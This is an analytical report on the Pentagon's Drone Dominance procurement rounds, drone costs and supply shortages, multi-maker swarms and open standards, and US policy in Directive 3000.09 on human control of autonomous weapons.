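Michael's main example of AI in combat was the Drone Dominance Program, which buys drones for human pilots to fly. The Department of War introduced the programme as a case of "autonomous AI" in its account of the Tampa panel. In June, its *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) called the drones "artificial intelligence-enabled". Neither account of the panel quotes Michael calling them autonomous. Some of the drones can steer themselves to a target their pilot has chosen, but the programme does not require this, and there is no public evidence that any of them picks its own targets.

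### Who chooses the target and who steers

The programme's main purchases are one-way attack drones, which carry an explosive and destroy themselves on impact. Such drones come in three kinds:

| Kind | Who chooses the target | Who steers at the end | Example from the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted | Pilot | Pilot | Skycutter's Shrike 10-F |
| Lock-on | Pilot | Software | Neros's Archer AI |
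| Self-selecting | Software | Software | None known |

A piloted first-person-view drone sends video to its pilot, who steers it until impact. The signals travel by radio or through a thin optical fibre, which unwinds behind the drone and is immune to jamming. The Shrike 10-F, which won the first round, can use a fibre, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). Skycutter developed it with SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer.

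With a lock-on drone, the pilot flies until the target appears on the screen and then marks it. Software looks for the marked pattern in each video frame and steers to keep it in the centre. The drone can therefore finish its attack if jamming, trees or buildings cut the link in the last few seconds. But it can make mistakes a pilot might not, such as following a similar vehicle that crosses in front of the right one. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports Neros's claim that the Archer AI flies itself to an "operator-selected target".

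A self-selecting drone needs only an area to search and a description of what to attack. Its software finds a match and attacks it without anyone approving that particular target.

Automated target recognition, software that labels objects in video, can be part of a lock-on drone or a self-selecting one. The software is an aid if it draws a box around a truck and waits for the pilot, but if it attacks without waiting, the drone has chosen its own target. Travis Metz, who manages the programme, told a Senate hearing in March that some first-round drones used target recognition "for the last 100 meters" (Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026)). A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in under four seconds, so the pilot had very likely already pointed it at the target.

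The least clear case is Perennial Autonomy, which won the long-range part of the second round and claimed "precise, autonomous engagement" for its drones. The phrase could mean that the drones lock on to a target chosen by an operator or that they select targets themselves, and the company did not say who chose the targets. Lock-on is more likely because military operators flew the missions.

### What the rules require

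The programme's rules encourage autonomy but do not require it. S2MARTS's *Drone Dominance Program* (2026), the official request to companies for the second round, lists several features of "particular interest", including locking onto a target, recognising targets automatically, navigating around obstacles, and letting one operator control several drones. It states that "these attributes are not mandatory requirements", but expects drones that have them to score better than ones a pilot must steer all the time. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet II* described manual piloting as "the floor, not the ceiling" when summarising the same message from Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, who helps run the tests, to companies at a trade show.

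"Autonomous" therefore describes the programme's goal better than it describes its purchases. Owen West, then its senior adviser and now head of the Defense Innovation Unit, told senators that he wanted to "plow in autonomy" by the second or third round. In October the unit was still looking for about 100 pilots from across the services (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon recruits drone pilots from across services for upcoming competition*). They were to fly in the third round (Udinmwen, 2026, *Only five months of flying experience could get you a spot*).

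Metz also told the senators that operators are "on the loop on this 100 percent of the time", which normally means that a person can stop an attack. That is hard to reconcile with another feature the second-round request favours, software that continues the mission after the command link fails. The pilot can't call the drone off at that point, although with a lock-on drone the pilot has at least chosen the target by then.

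### The approved list

Before the programme, different parts of the Pentagon bought drones in small batches, with little coordination, from a "blue list" of approved products. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, Michael told the Tampa audience that companies struggled to get onto the list. He said a listed company that changed its drone, for example by fitting a better radio, risked having to certify it again and losing its place, so it was safer to keep selling the old version.

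Neither account of the panel names a company that held back an improvement for this reason, but the incentive is plausible. The new programme reverses it by making companies compete again about every six months. A winner that doesn't improve its drones may lose the next round, and the second-round rules encourage companies to make improvements even between the qualifying event and the main test. A company that isn't selected can apply again.

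### The gauntlets

The department calls the rounds "gauntlets". It announces how many drones it will buy and at what price, has troops test the entries, and gives the largest orders to the highest-ranked companies. This is an advance market commitment, in which a buyer promises to buy a product that meets its standard before companies have built the capacity to make it.

| Round | Date | Companies tested | Winners | Planned order | Price per drone |
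|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | February to March 2026 | 25 | 11 | 30,000 | $5,000 on average |
| II | Late summer 2026 | 19 | 9 | 60,000 | $4,500 (long range), $3,500 (close quarters) |
| 2.5 | Planned for October 2026 | Not known | Not known | 1,200 reusable bombers | About $26,700 |
| III | Planned for spring 2027 | – | – | Not known | Not known |
| IV | Planned for autumn 2027 | – | – | Not known | Not known |

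About 100 soldiers, marines and special operators took part in the first round at Fort Benning in Georgia, with two hours of training on each drone. They scored missions such as hitting a target 10 kilometres away, and said whether they would take the drone to war. Skycutter came first with 99.3 points, ahead of Neros with 87.5 and Napatree with 80.3, according to DroneXL (2026). According to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Selects 11 Finalists For Potential Orders After First Gauntlet*, ModalAI came fourth and Auterion fifth, followed by Ukrainian Defense Drones and Griffon Aerospace. Nokturnal AI, Halo Aeronautics and Ascent Aerosystems came next, and Farage Precision took the eleventh and last winning place.

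The second round was harder to enter. In June, 49 companies brought 79 designs to a qualifying event in Michigan, and only 19 companies qualified, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *19 Companies Out of 49 Contenders Qualify For Drone Dominance Gauntlet 2*. The rules also required each company to build and deliver 120 drones on time before the main test at Fort Carson, Colorado. Troops there flew two types of mission, long-range strikes at 5 to 20 kilometres and close-quarters attacks at under 2 kilometres, including inside buildings. The plans called for jamming both radio links and satellite navigation.

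Perennial led the long-range ranking, followed by Hyperscale, Neros, Skycutter and Swarm Defense Technologies, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Neros led the close-quarters ranking, followed by ORQA US, XTEND Reality, Vector and ModalAI. Placing in both rankings earned Neros an order for 14,000 drones, nearly a quarter of the total.

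The judges considered how the drones performed, what the troops thought of them, and how well each company could make them without banned parts. The department publishes the ranking but not the formula, so outsiders can't tell whether a company ranked high because its drones hit more targets or because it was rated well on manufacturing.

Officials presented the second round as a large technical advance, saying that all 11 long-range designs had reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24% of first-round drones had reached 10. The comparison favours the newer drones because the qualifying event had already removed any long-range design that could not fly 10 kilometres. Companies could also now enter a drone built only for distance, while first-round drones had to do both jobs. A drone that reached 15 kilometres could not necessarily hit a target there.

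The 24% is more informative about the first round. If it refers to the 25 companies' designs, only six reached 10 kilometres, so the department ordered drones from at least five winners, out of 11, whose designs did not. Burkardt defended that kind of choice when he told companies the programme was happy with "the 60 percent solution" and would work out the rest later. That is reasonable for drones used up in training, but much less so for drones troops will depend on in a war.

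Unlike the other drones, the bombers drop their munitions and return. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that officials wanted another cheap way to strike besides one-way drones. They plan to spend $32 million on 1,200 bombers, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Launches New ‘Gauntlet’ Mission C Competition*. At that price, a bomber carrying one munition per flight would have to survive about six flights to cost less per attack than a $4,500 one-way drone. Since the bombers are meant to carry several munitions, fewer flights should be enough.

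### What a drone costs

The official budget of $1.1 billion for 200,000 drones works out to $5,500 each, but the contract prices are lower. Defense Daily's *DoD Seeks Solutions For $150 Million First Phase Of Drone Dominance Program* reported a first-round average of $5,000. The second-round average is $4,000, because the department planned to buy equal numbers at $4,500 and $3,500.

However, the second-round prices do not include the munition, which costs another $3,250. Companies must supply a live or training munition with at least 60% of their drones. This raises the average price to $5,950 per drone, slightly above the budgeted figure. A long-range drone with a warhead costs $7,750.

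The rest of the plan depends on further price cuts. The second round should cost at least $357 million with munitions. That, the $150 million for the first round, and the $32 million for bombers leave about $561 million for the last 110,000 drones, or $5,100 each. If munitions stay at the same price and proportion, each drone can cost no more than about $3,150 without them. The department's target is roughly $3,000, so the plan is affordable with little to spare.

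The department's earlier goals were more ambitious. It first planned to buy more than 300,000 drones for just over $1 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon To Spend $1 Billion On Rapidly Delivering Over 300,000 Small Drones*. In March, Metz still hoped for a price below $2,000.

Even the current prices are a large improvement if the drones are comparable to what the Pentagon bought before. West told senators that the Pentagon had been paying $30,000 or $40,000 for a small drone of this type. Metz estimated that Ukraine's drones cost far less, from about $500 to the low thousands, and that the country would build about 500,000 a month in 2026. At that rate, Ukraine would produce the programme's entire 200,000 in about 12 days.

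The "by 2027" deadline is also loose. In *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (West and Metz, 2026), the two officials gave the date as January 2028. If the last round ends in autumn 2027 and companies again have five months to deliver, some drones will probably arrive even later.

### Late deliveries and scarce parts

First-round winners had to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. Roblin (2026) reported in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* on 25 August, more than five months after the competition, that the winners had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on the programme's public tracker, or 60%. Officials have always put the order at 30,000, which would make the share 45%. They may have held back some of the 30,000 for bonus orders, since Neros received one for 2,000 more drones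 after finishing early, but the gap between the two totals remains unexplained.

Only three of the 11 companies had delivered everything: Neros, Griffon Aerospace and Ukrainian Defense Drones. The tracker listed all deliveries from Ukrainian Defense Drones, Skycutter and ModalAI as "pending inspection", which could mean faulty parts or just slow paperwork. Perennial, which had replaced third-placed Napatree, had no deliveries on the tracker, though it had supplied other drones directly to military units.

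Roblin blamed the delays on a shortage of permitted parts, which is very likely the main cause because so many companies were late at once. US law bars the military from buying drones with certain critical components from "covered countries", including China. The second round added motors and batteries to the programme's restrictions, and later rounds will be stricter. The department prefers American parts but still allows those from allied countries.

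Motors are one example of this difficulty. Senator Jeanne Shaheen told the March hearing that only one American company, ePropelled in New Hampshire, made drone propulsion motors. A typical first-person-view drone has four motors, so the second round alone could need about 240,000. When another senator asked whether ePropelled could produce at scale, Metz said it could not yet but would.

Fibre is scarce too. At Burkardt's session, participants discussed spools that cost $100 or $1,000 depending on the country of origin. At the higher price, a spool would add more than a fifth to the cost of a long-range drone. Burkardt said he had no "clean answer".

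Officials partly intended the shortages. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* describes the rounds as a way to expose bottlenecks in motors, batteries and radios. Once large orders show which parts are in short supply, the Office of Strategic Capital and a second Pentagon office that supports suppliers can lend to companies that make those parts. Michael told the Tampa audience that this money was for components whose production no single drone maker could move to the United States by itself. In March West said that the lenders "stand at the ready", so the loans were still only planned then.

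Factories financed by loans take time to build, and the second-round deadlines are close. If the department placed its orders when it announced the winners in mid-September, the first 30,000 drones were due around the beginning of December. Companies lose 20% of the price on drones that arrive more than five months after the order, and the department may cancel any not delivered within eight months. The penalties give companies a good reason to refuse orders they can't fill, but don't increase the supply of motors.

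### Criticism from senators, companies and auditors

Senators from both parties supported the programme at the March hearing, but several thought it too slow or too small. Shaheen, who had just returned from Odesa, said that Ukrainians change their drones every two weeks. Metz replied that the six-month cycle applies to the physical drone, and that companies may retrain the software nightly or weekly. His reply addresses much of her concern about software, but not about radios or cameras. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether West and Metz, who run the programme, had been to Ukraine. West had last visited in 2018, and Metz had never been, although members of his team had.

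Senator Mazie Hirono worried that the drones would become obsolete in storage. Metz replied that troops would use them within months, mostly in training, and that the military needs hundreds of thousands a year for training alone. The programme is therefore a weaker example of AI in combat than the department's account of the panel implies. The American one-way drones that struck Iran at the start of the war were a larger model from a different effort.

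Companies complained about how few of them win. Burkardt replied that every extra model means more manuals, training and spare parts for troops to manage. He also contrasted his three to five winners per mission with an older approach in which a single company could win a ten-year, $20 billion contract.

No audit of the programme appears to be public. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) covers a GAO report on the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office, which Hegseth had ordered cut from 126 civilian positions to 30. Its staff warned that the services could use fast purchasing routes to avoid tests the law requires. The article does not mention Drone Dominance, but the concern applies because the Defense Innovation Unit and the Test Resource Management Center, which run the programme and its tests, both belong to Michael's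 organisation. The troops who fly the drones provide a useful check, but they do not control the formula or decide what the public sees.

### Whether steady demand produces better drones

The economic case for the programme is that a company that knows how many drones the government will buy, and at what price, can raise private money to build factories and hire engineers. Larger output lowers the cost of each drone, and another competition six months later rewards whoever has improved most. Tague, the investor on the Tampa panel, stressed that the government's commitment has to last, because "you can't build against" a signal that is short-term or keeps changing.

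The promise has attracted companies. Metz said in Autonomy Global's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* that the first round drew hundreds of submissions. DroneLife (2026) noted that the winners were mostly specialist drone makers instead of the large contractors that usually dominate military aviation. Some companies can also work quickly, such as Swarm Defense, which built prototype bombers in under three weeks, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*.

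The falling prices are weaker evidence because the department sets them. They show what companies will accept, which may be less than a drone costs to make. A company with patient investors may sell at a loss to win a place in the market, but it would have to raise its prices or close when the money ran out.

That is close to what Tague feared when he warned of a "hype cycle" of overinvestment. He said that if many companies fail, capital will "dry up" and so will innovation. The programme is designed to eliminate many companies. Only nine of the 49 at the June qualifier won orders, and the department expects just three to five winners in the final round. Even companies that deliver on time can lose. Griffon and Ukrainian Defense Drones, two of the three companies that completed their first-round orders, won nothing in the second round.

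Burkardt advised the losers to become suppliers and sell their best component to the winners. This could save some of the investment and ease the shortage of parts, but a company that assembles drones from motors it buys can't easily start making motors.

Murphy Dougherty of Govini argued that planning can prevent such shortages. In her example, a drone's wooden propeller came from too few suppliers, but Govini had found alternatives before the war, so production continued. The drone took seven months to go from concept to delivery. Her account is plausible, but it comes from the company that sold the analysis, and nobody can say how production would have gone without it. The approach also depends on alternative suppliers existing. Many workshops can carve a propeller, but a search for American motor makers would have found only one.

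Tague also has a stake in the argument because his firm gains from large, long-lasting government orders. His warning is more credible than his praise, since investors rarely benefit from talk of a bubble in their own market. But the warning also gives the government a reason to keep buying. The programme's money is due to run out with the final round. If the military then wants 200,000 drones a year for training, at $3,000 each without munitions, it will have to find $600 million a year elsewhere in its budget.

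## Drone swarms built from several makers' machines

A swarm is a group of drones that share information in flight and adjust to one another. If one finds a radar, others can turn towards it, and if one crashes, another can take over its target. Michael claimed that mixing several makers' drones multiplies combat power by "10 to 100x". Neither account of the panel gives a calculation behind that figure, and no published test results for a mixed swarm appear to support it.

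### How a swarm differs from a light show

A hundred drones with a pilot each are not a swarm, even if the pilots talk by radio. A typical drone light show is not a swarm either, because a computer works out each drone's path before take-off. The drones do not react to one another during the show, so if one fails, it leaves a hole in the picture.

According to Inside Unmanned Systems, Michael said he had watched videos of drones flying in formation at concerts and concluded that the military had to do better. The shows are good evidence that many drones can fly precisely at once, but weaker evidence that they can cooperate, since people usually coordinate them in advance.

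Swarm Defense, a winner in the second Drone Dominance round, developed its software over eight years of drone shows and says the software adjusts flight paths in real time to prevent collisions, according to The Droning Company. A military swarm would also have to find targets, divide them up and change its plan when the enemy shoots down some of its drones.

Small drones already showed the basic behaviours in a 2016 test at China Lake, California, where they made collective decisions, adapted their formation and showed "self-healing", GovConWire reported. The Pentagon now wants people to be able to direct such groups easily. Three of its units are running a contest worth up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", according to ExecutiveGov. The software must turn spoken or typed orders into instructions for a whole fleet, combine the drones' data in real time and stay within limits the operator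 sets, NextGen Defense reported.

### Open architecture

Drones from different makers can work together only if they can exchange data and commands. Open architecture means published technical standards that let equipment do this regardless of who made it.

Suppose one company's scout drone spots a truck and another company's armed drone is nearby. The scout has to send the truck's position over a radio signal the armed drone can receive, in a format its software can read. Both drones also have to interpret the numbers the same way. If one company measures altitude from sea level and the other from the ground, the armed drone may fly into a hill. The drones also need a common rule for dividing up targets, or several may attack the same truck.

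A common standard also saves a lot of work. Nine companies won orders in the second Drone Dominance round. Connecting every pair directly would take 36 translators, but connecting each company to a shared standard would take nine.

Michael said the department is requiring open architecture in new systems. It is trying to add application programming interfaces (documented ways for one program to send requests to another) to old systems, and is using AI code generation to rework how they communicate. For example, an engineer might give an AI tool a drone's manual and recordings of its messages, ask it to write a translator, and test the result in a simulator and then in flight.

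The plan is sensible because translating between message formats is tedious, well defined and fairly easy to test. But code can't make a radio transmit on a frequency its hardware doesn't support, and it doesn't give the department the right to change software that a company owns. Special operations commanders had also complained about that restriction. An old drone built to follow a fixed route may be unable to act on messages even once it can read them.

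Tague, the investor on the panel, proposed dividing each drone into a platform and a payload. The platform is the structure, propulsion and basic software. It should follow a few open standards and change little for years, because factories need a stable design to produce cheaply in large numbers. The payload includes sensors, weapons, jamming equipment and autonomy software. Companies should compete on the payload and keep their intellectual property there. "I should be able to plug in a new payload very easily," Tague said.

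This would work well for cameras and warheads, but less easily for autonomy software. If each company keeps its own software, the drones may exchange positions but be unable to plan an attack together. The open standard would therefore have to cover how drones offer, accept and hand over tasks, which is one of the things companies want to compete on.

Another solution is to run one company's software on many makers' drones. Lockheed Martin says any drone that meets the company's basic requirements can join a swarm run by its software. This is simpler, but the military would then depend on one software supplier, and Michael wants to avoid that kind of lock-in.

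### What a gain of 10 to 100 times would take

Coordination could greatly increase the number of drones that get past a defence. In a hypothetical example, a defence can stop 40 drones per wave and then needs time to reload. The attacker has 100 drones, 50 from each of two makers. If the two groups can't coordinate and arrive separately, ten from each get through, or 20 in total. If they arrive together, 60 get through, three times as many.

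The gain changes sharply with the strength of the defence:

| Drones the defence can stop per wave | Get through if the groups arrive separately | Get through if they arrive together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | None |
| 20 | 60 | 80 | 1.3 times |
| 40 | 20 | 60 | 3 times |
| 48 | 4 | 52 | 13 times |
| 49 | 2 | 51 | 25.5 times |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | No ratio, since the first figure is zero |
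| 100 | 0 | 0 | None |

If the defence can stop *c* drones per wave, and *c* is less than 50, the gain is (100 − *c*) ÷ (100 − 2*c*). The gain exceeds ten only when the defence can stop nearly all of one group. With two groups of any size, a hundredfold gain requires a defence that would stop all but about one drone in 200 from each group, and an attacker can't count on facing such a defence.

Adding more groups doesn't increase the gain much. Against the original defence, ten groups of 50 would get 100 drones through separately and 460 together, a gain of 4.6 times. The gain stays below five times however many groups the attacker adds.

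It can also disappear for other reasons. If a jammer defeats 40% of the drones no matter how many arrive, 60 of the 100 get through either way. If there are only 20 targets and one drone is enough to destroy each, 60 drones achieve no more than 20 drones that divide the targets well would.

Sharing information also lets drones divide up the targets. If 20 drones each pick one of 20 targets at random, they will hit about 13 on average, because some will pick the same one. Drones that agree on who takes which target can hit all 20.

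A swarm from a single maker could get all these gains too. Drones from two makers could also arrive together without shared software if their operators agreed on a time. Mixing makers helps most when the military already owns drones that can't work together, when one company makes the best scout and another the best jammer, or when no company can deliver enough drones alone. The last case is realistic, given the late deliveries in the first Drone Dominance round.

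A severalfold gain is therefore plausible, and a tenfold gain is possible in favourable conditions. A hundredfold gain is very unlikely as a general rule. To support Michael's range, the department would have to test mixed and single-maker swarms of equal cost against the same defence many times and count the targets each type destroyed.

### Tests so far

The published tests are much more modest. At Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator commanded three Auterion strike drones at once and destroyed three targets with live warheads. Service members ran the operation with Auterion and another company, Kraken Kinetics. The account carries the name of Michael's office at the Department of War but reads like a company press release. It calls this the first "true one-to-many lethal strike" by a company using small, cheap drones.

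That is useful progress, because one person did work that would normally take three pilots. But it is unclear from the account whether the drones exchanged information or simply carried out three orders from the operator. There were also too few drones to show how a large group would behave.

Lockheed Martin tested self-organising drones launched from a truck, with one operator managing the group. The drones locked on to their targets during the final approach, a step towards intercepting other drones. Lockheed listed mixed swarms for both attack and defence as future work.

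The department planned a more relevant test for 22–26 June 2026. It invited companies to work on swarms of different kinds of drone at a "Crucible" run by Swarm Forge, the pace-setting project for new ways of fighting with AI. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that organisers wanted communications links that could survive interference and expected to choose companies for awards. The invitation did not explicitly address how troops should fight with a swarm. The department does not appear to have published the results, so it is unclear whether any mixed swarm worked there.

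### Jamming, shared faults and security

Jamming is a particular problem for swarms because drones that can't communicate can't adjust to one another. They can still follow a plan made before take-off, much as drones in a light show do. Optical fibres avoid jamming, but drones that use them can share information only through their ground stations. Radio channels also become crowded as a swarm grows. A hundred drones form 4,950 pairs, so every drone in a large swarm can't communicate directly with every other. Designers can let drones communicate only with their neighbours, which saves capacity but spreads information more slowly.

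Shared faults are harder to spot in advance. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 5% chance of failing in an attack. If the failures are independent, about five drones will fail in a typical attack and the rest will continue. If all 100 run software with the same fault, and 5% of attacks trigger it, the whole swarm will fail in one attack out of 20. The average loss is the same, but the second swarm is much riskier to rely on. Using several makers reduces this risk only if their software actually differs. Even then, a fault in the common standard, or in a translator that several drones use, could still disable every drone that relies on it.

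An enemy who learned to forge messages in the common format could also send false targets to every maker's drones, not just one company's. Encryption and digital signatures make forgery much harder, but drones carry the keys, and the enemy will capture some drones, so swarms need a way to reject a captured drone quickly. Outside experts can find weaknesses in a published standard that a private design might hide, so publishing a standard doesn't make it insecure. But every AI-written translator adds code that somebody has to check.

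Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in March that fear of software vulnerabilities was one reason the military could not buy cheap Chinese drones. In June Hegseth ordered the department's acquisition chief to work with Michael and the chief information officer to protect the supply chains of unmanned systems from infiltration and to support the systems' cybersecurity.

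### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) tests drones and the software that coordinates them. It took over from Replicator, a 2023 plan to field huge numbers of cheap drones against China. According to an opinion article in Defense One, Replicator progressed slowly partly because it lacked steady money and a permanent home. According to Wicker, the DAWG was to lead work on larger one-way attack drones and small unmanned boats, while Drone Dominance focused on the smallest aircraft.

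Special operators have close ties to the DAWG. On 28 April Admiral Bradley told senators that SOCOM was "the only Joint Force provider" to the group, in testimony excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *SOF at the Edge* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described the DAWG as a little-known office that works with US commandos to test systems. Michael was therefore speaking at the convention of the force most likely to try mixed swarms first.

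The DAWG received $225.9 million in the 2026 fiscal year, and the administration requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027. This increase of about 242 times greatly exaggerates the growth in testing. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion of the request was for "all unmanned efforts", including purchases, training and maintenance. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the military services would carry out many of the programmes, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The whole department sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, so a fourfold increase is a fairer estimate, though the categories may not match exactly.

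### The new manager and the planned command

On 29 June Hegseth created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems and placed the DAWG under it. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives the manager authority over swarming software and lets the manager set and enforce open-architecture standards. The manager may also stop a system from reaching troops, as far as the law allows. Scanlon's *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026) reported that large programmes such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft stay with the services. But the manager must coordinate with those programmes on data and communications standards, which matters if small drones are to work with large ones.

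The post was vacant at first. On 30 September Hegseth gave it to Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit. Under the June order, the manager answered to the deputy secretary, but West reports directly to Hegseth, according to *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'* (Vincent, 2026). Michael's office gives the manager administrative support, and Michael sits on the manager's executive board, but West now has the main authority to enforce the open architecture that Michael promoted in Tampa.

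Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command that day, to link drone buying more closely with combat use. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would have some powers that normally belong to a military service. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported that senators had proposed a similar command in June. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that each service would also set up its own component.

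West and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead the preparations under the name Project Agincourt. On 30 November they issued a memo with four deadlines, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and direct the services to set up robotics careers |
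| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's proposed powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Send President Trump a choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Have the command ready for its first operations |

The last date is the least certain because a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. Its start-up money also depends on a reconciliation bill that may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. Work on mixed swarms need not wait for the command, since West can already set common standards as portfolio manager.

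## When a weapon may act without a human decision

Large groups of drones can arrive faster than a person can approve a shot at each one. In Tampa, Michael used this problem and two others to argue that some weapons should act without a human decision. Existing US policy could allow this in all three cases. But his examples involve defence against objects, so they offer little support for weapons that would choose people to attack.

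### In, on and out of the loop

Military planners describe human control by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing.

| Place | What the person does | Example | Pentagon term |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each attack | A pilot marks a truck and the drone steers itself into it | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | Watches, and can stop attacks the machine starts | A ship's gun fires by itself at incoming missiles while a sailor can switch it off | Operator-supervised autonomous |
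| Out of the loop | Neither | A drone out of radio contact searches an area and attacks any radar it finds | Autonomous |

The two sets of terms do not match exactly. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and let the weapon time each shot. An order to attack any tank of a certain model does not select a specific group, because the software would have to choose the individual tanks.

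A person on the loop also needs enough time to step in. If a weapon fires one second after picking a target and its operator needs five seconds to spot a mistake, the operator can end a run of errors but can't prevent the first one.

Even with nobody in or on the loop, people decide when to switch the weapon on, where it may search and what it may attack. Much of the dispute is about whether those earlier decisions are enough.

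### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. If a captain switches on a weapon for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, the Pentagon could accept that decision as enough human judgment.

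Other provisions make that judgement somewhat more concrete. The weapon has to work in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. Operators need a display they can understand and a clear way to switch functions off. Lawyers must also review the weapon.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research and engineering before development and from the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Michael holds the research and engineering post, so the department needs his approval to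 develop the kind of weapon he argued for in Tampa.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at "materiel", meaning equipment;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a jammer does.

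The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The weapon must still be tested and examined by lawyers.

Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification study on over-trust in AI, led the 2023 rewrite of the directive as a Pentagon official. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. After talking to advocates and experts, Breaking Defense reported that the rewrite added a flowchart and a working group to guide programme managers, but no major new limits.

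Outsiders can't tell how much the review restrains anyone, or whether it has ever stopped a weapon. Before the rewrite, when the policy was about ten years old, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. After the rewrite, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the review.

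The department has also described its policy wrongly. In June 2026 an official said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose its targets without an operator, so the statement is true only if "in the loop" means that a person switched the weapon on.

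### Whether the Pentagon has revised the directive

On 5 June 2026, about two weeks after the Tampa panel, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid use of AI. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. Officials may have missed the deadline or kept a revision private.

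Under the memorandum, all AI that national security agencies adopt must be "controllable", which hints at what a revision could require. The White House defined the term as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A strict reading would put a person at least on the loop, while a looser one could allow the software to be corrected only after a bad attack.

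Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the order and copied Michael. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or local civilians, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy who understood this could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

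Horowitz was less worried, and told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong reason to avoid weapons that might hit their own side, but this gives less protection to civilians far from any American soldier.

### Michael's test

Michael called the debate "a little ideological" and wanted it to be "more practical". According to Inside Unmanned Systems, he accepted that a human "on the loop for final decisions" is essential in some situations. The phrase mixes two arrangements, because a person who makes the final decision is in the loop rather than on it, though the magazine may have introduced the confusion.

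At the Hudson Institute three weeks later, Michael came closer to stating a rule. He said the department has policies on human oversight for things it controls and "that we can react in time to". On this view, a machine may decide only when there is no time for a person to. This practical rule can be applied to his own three cases.

### Clearing mines

Michael's example was an autonomous minesweeper that finds a mine and blows it up before the mine can damage a ship. The target is an object, and destroying it protects people. The machine could still hurt someone if it set off a charge near a diver or a fishing boat, or mistook a pipeline for a mine.

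A moored mine stays where it is, so an operator usually has plenty of time and could study a sonar image for ten minutes before approving the charge. The difficulty of communicating underwater is a good argument for autonomy, and it doesn't depend on human reaction time. Radio barely penetrates seawater, and sound carries little data. A submerged machine that had to surface for every approval would clear a channel slowly. That delay matters when mines threaten a route such as the Strait of Hormuz, where Michael told the Hudson audience he wanted to use a new mine detector.

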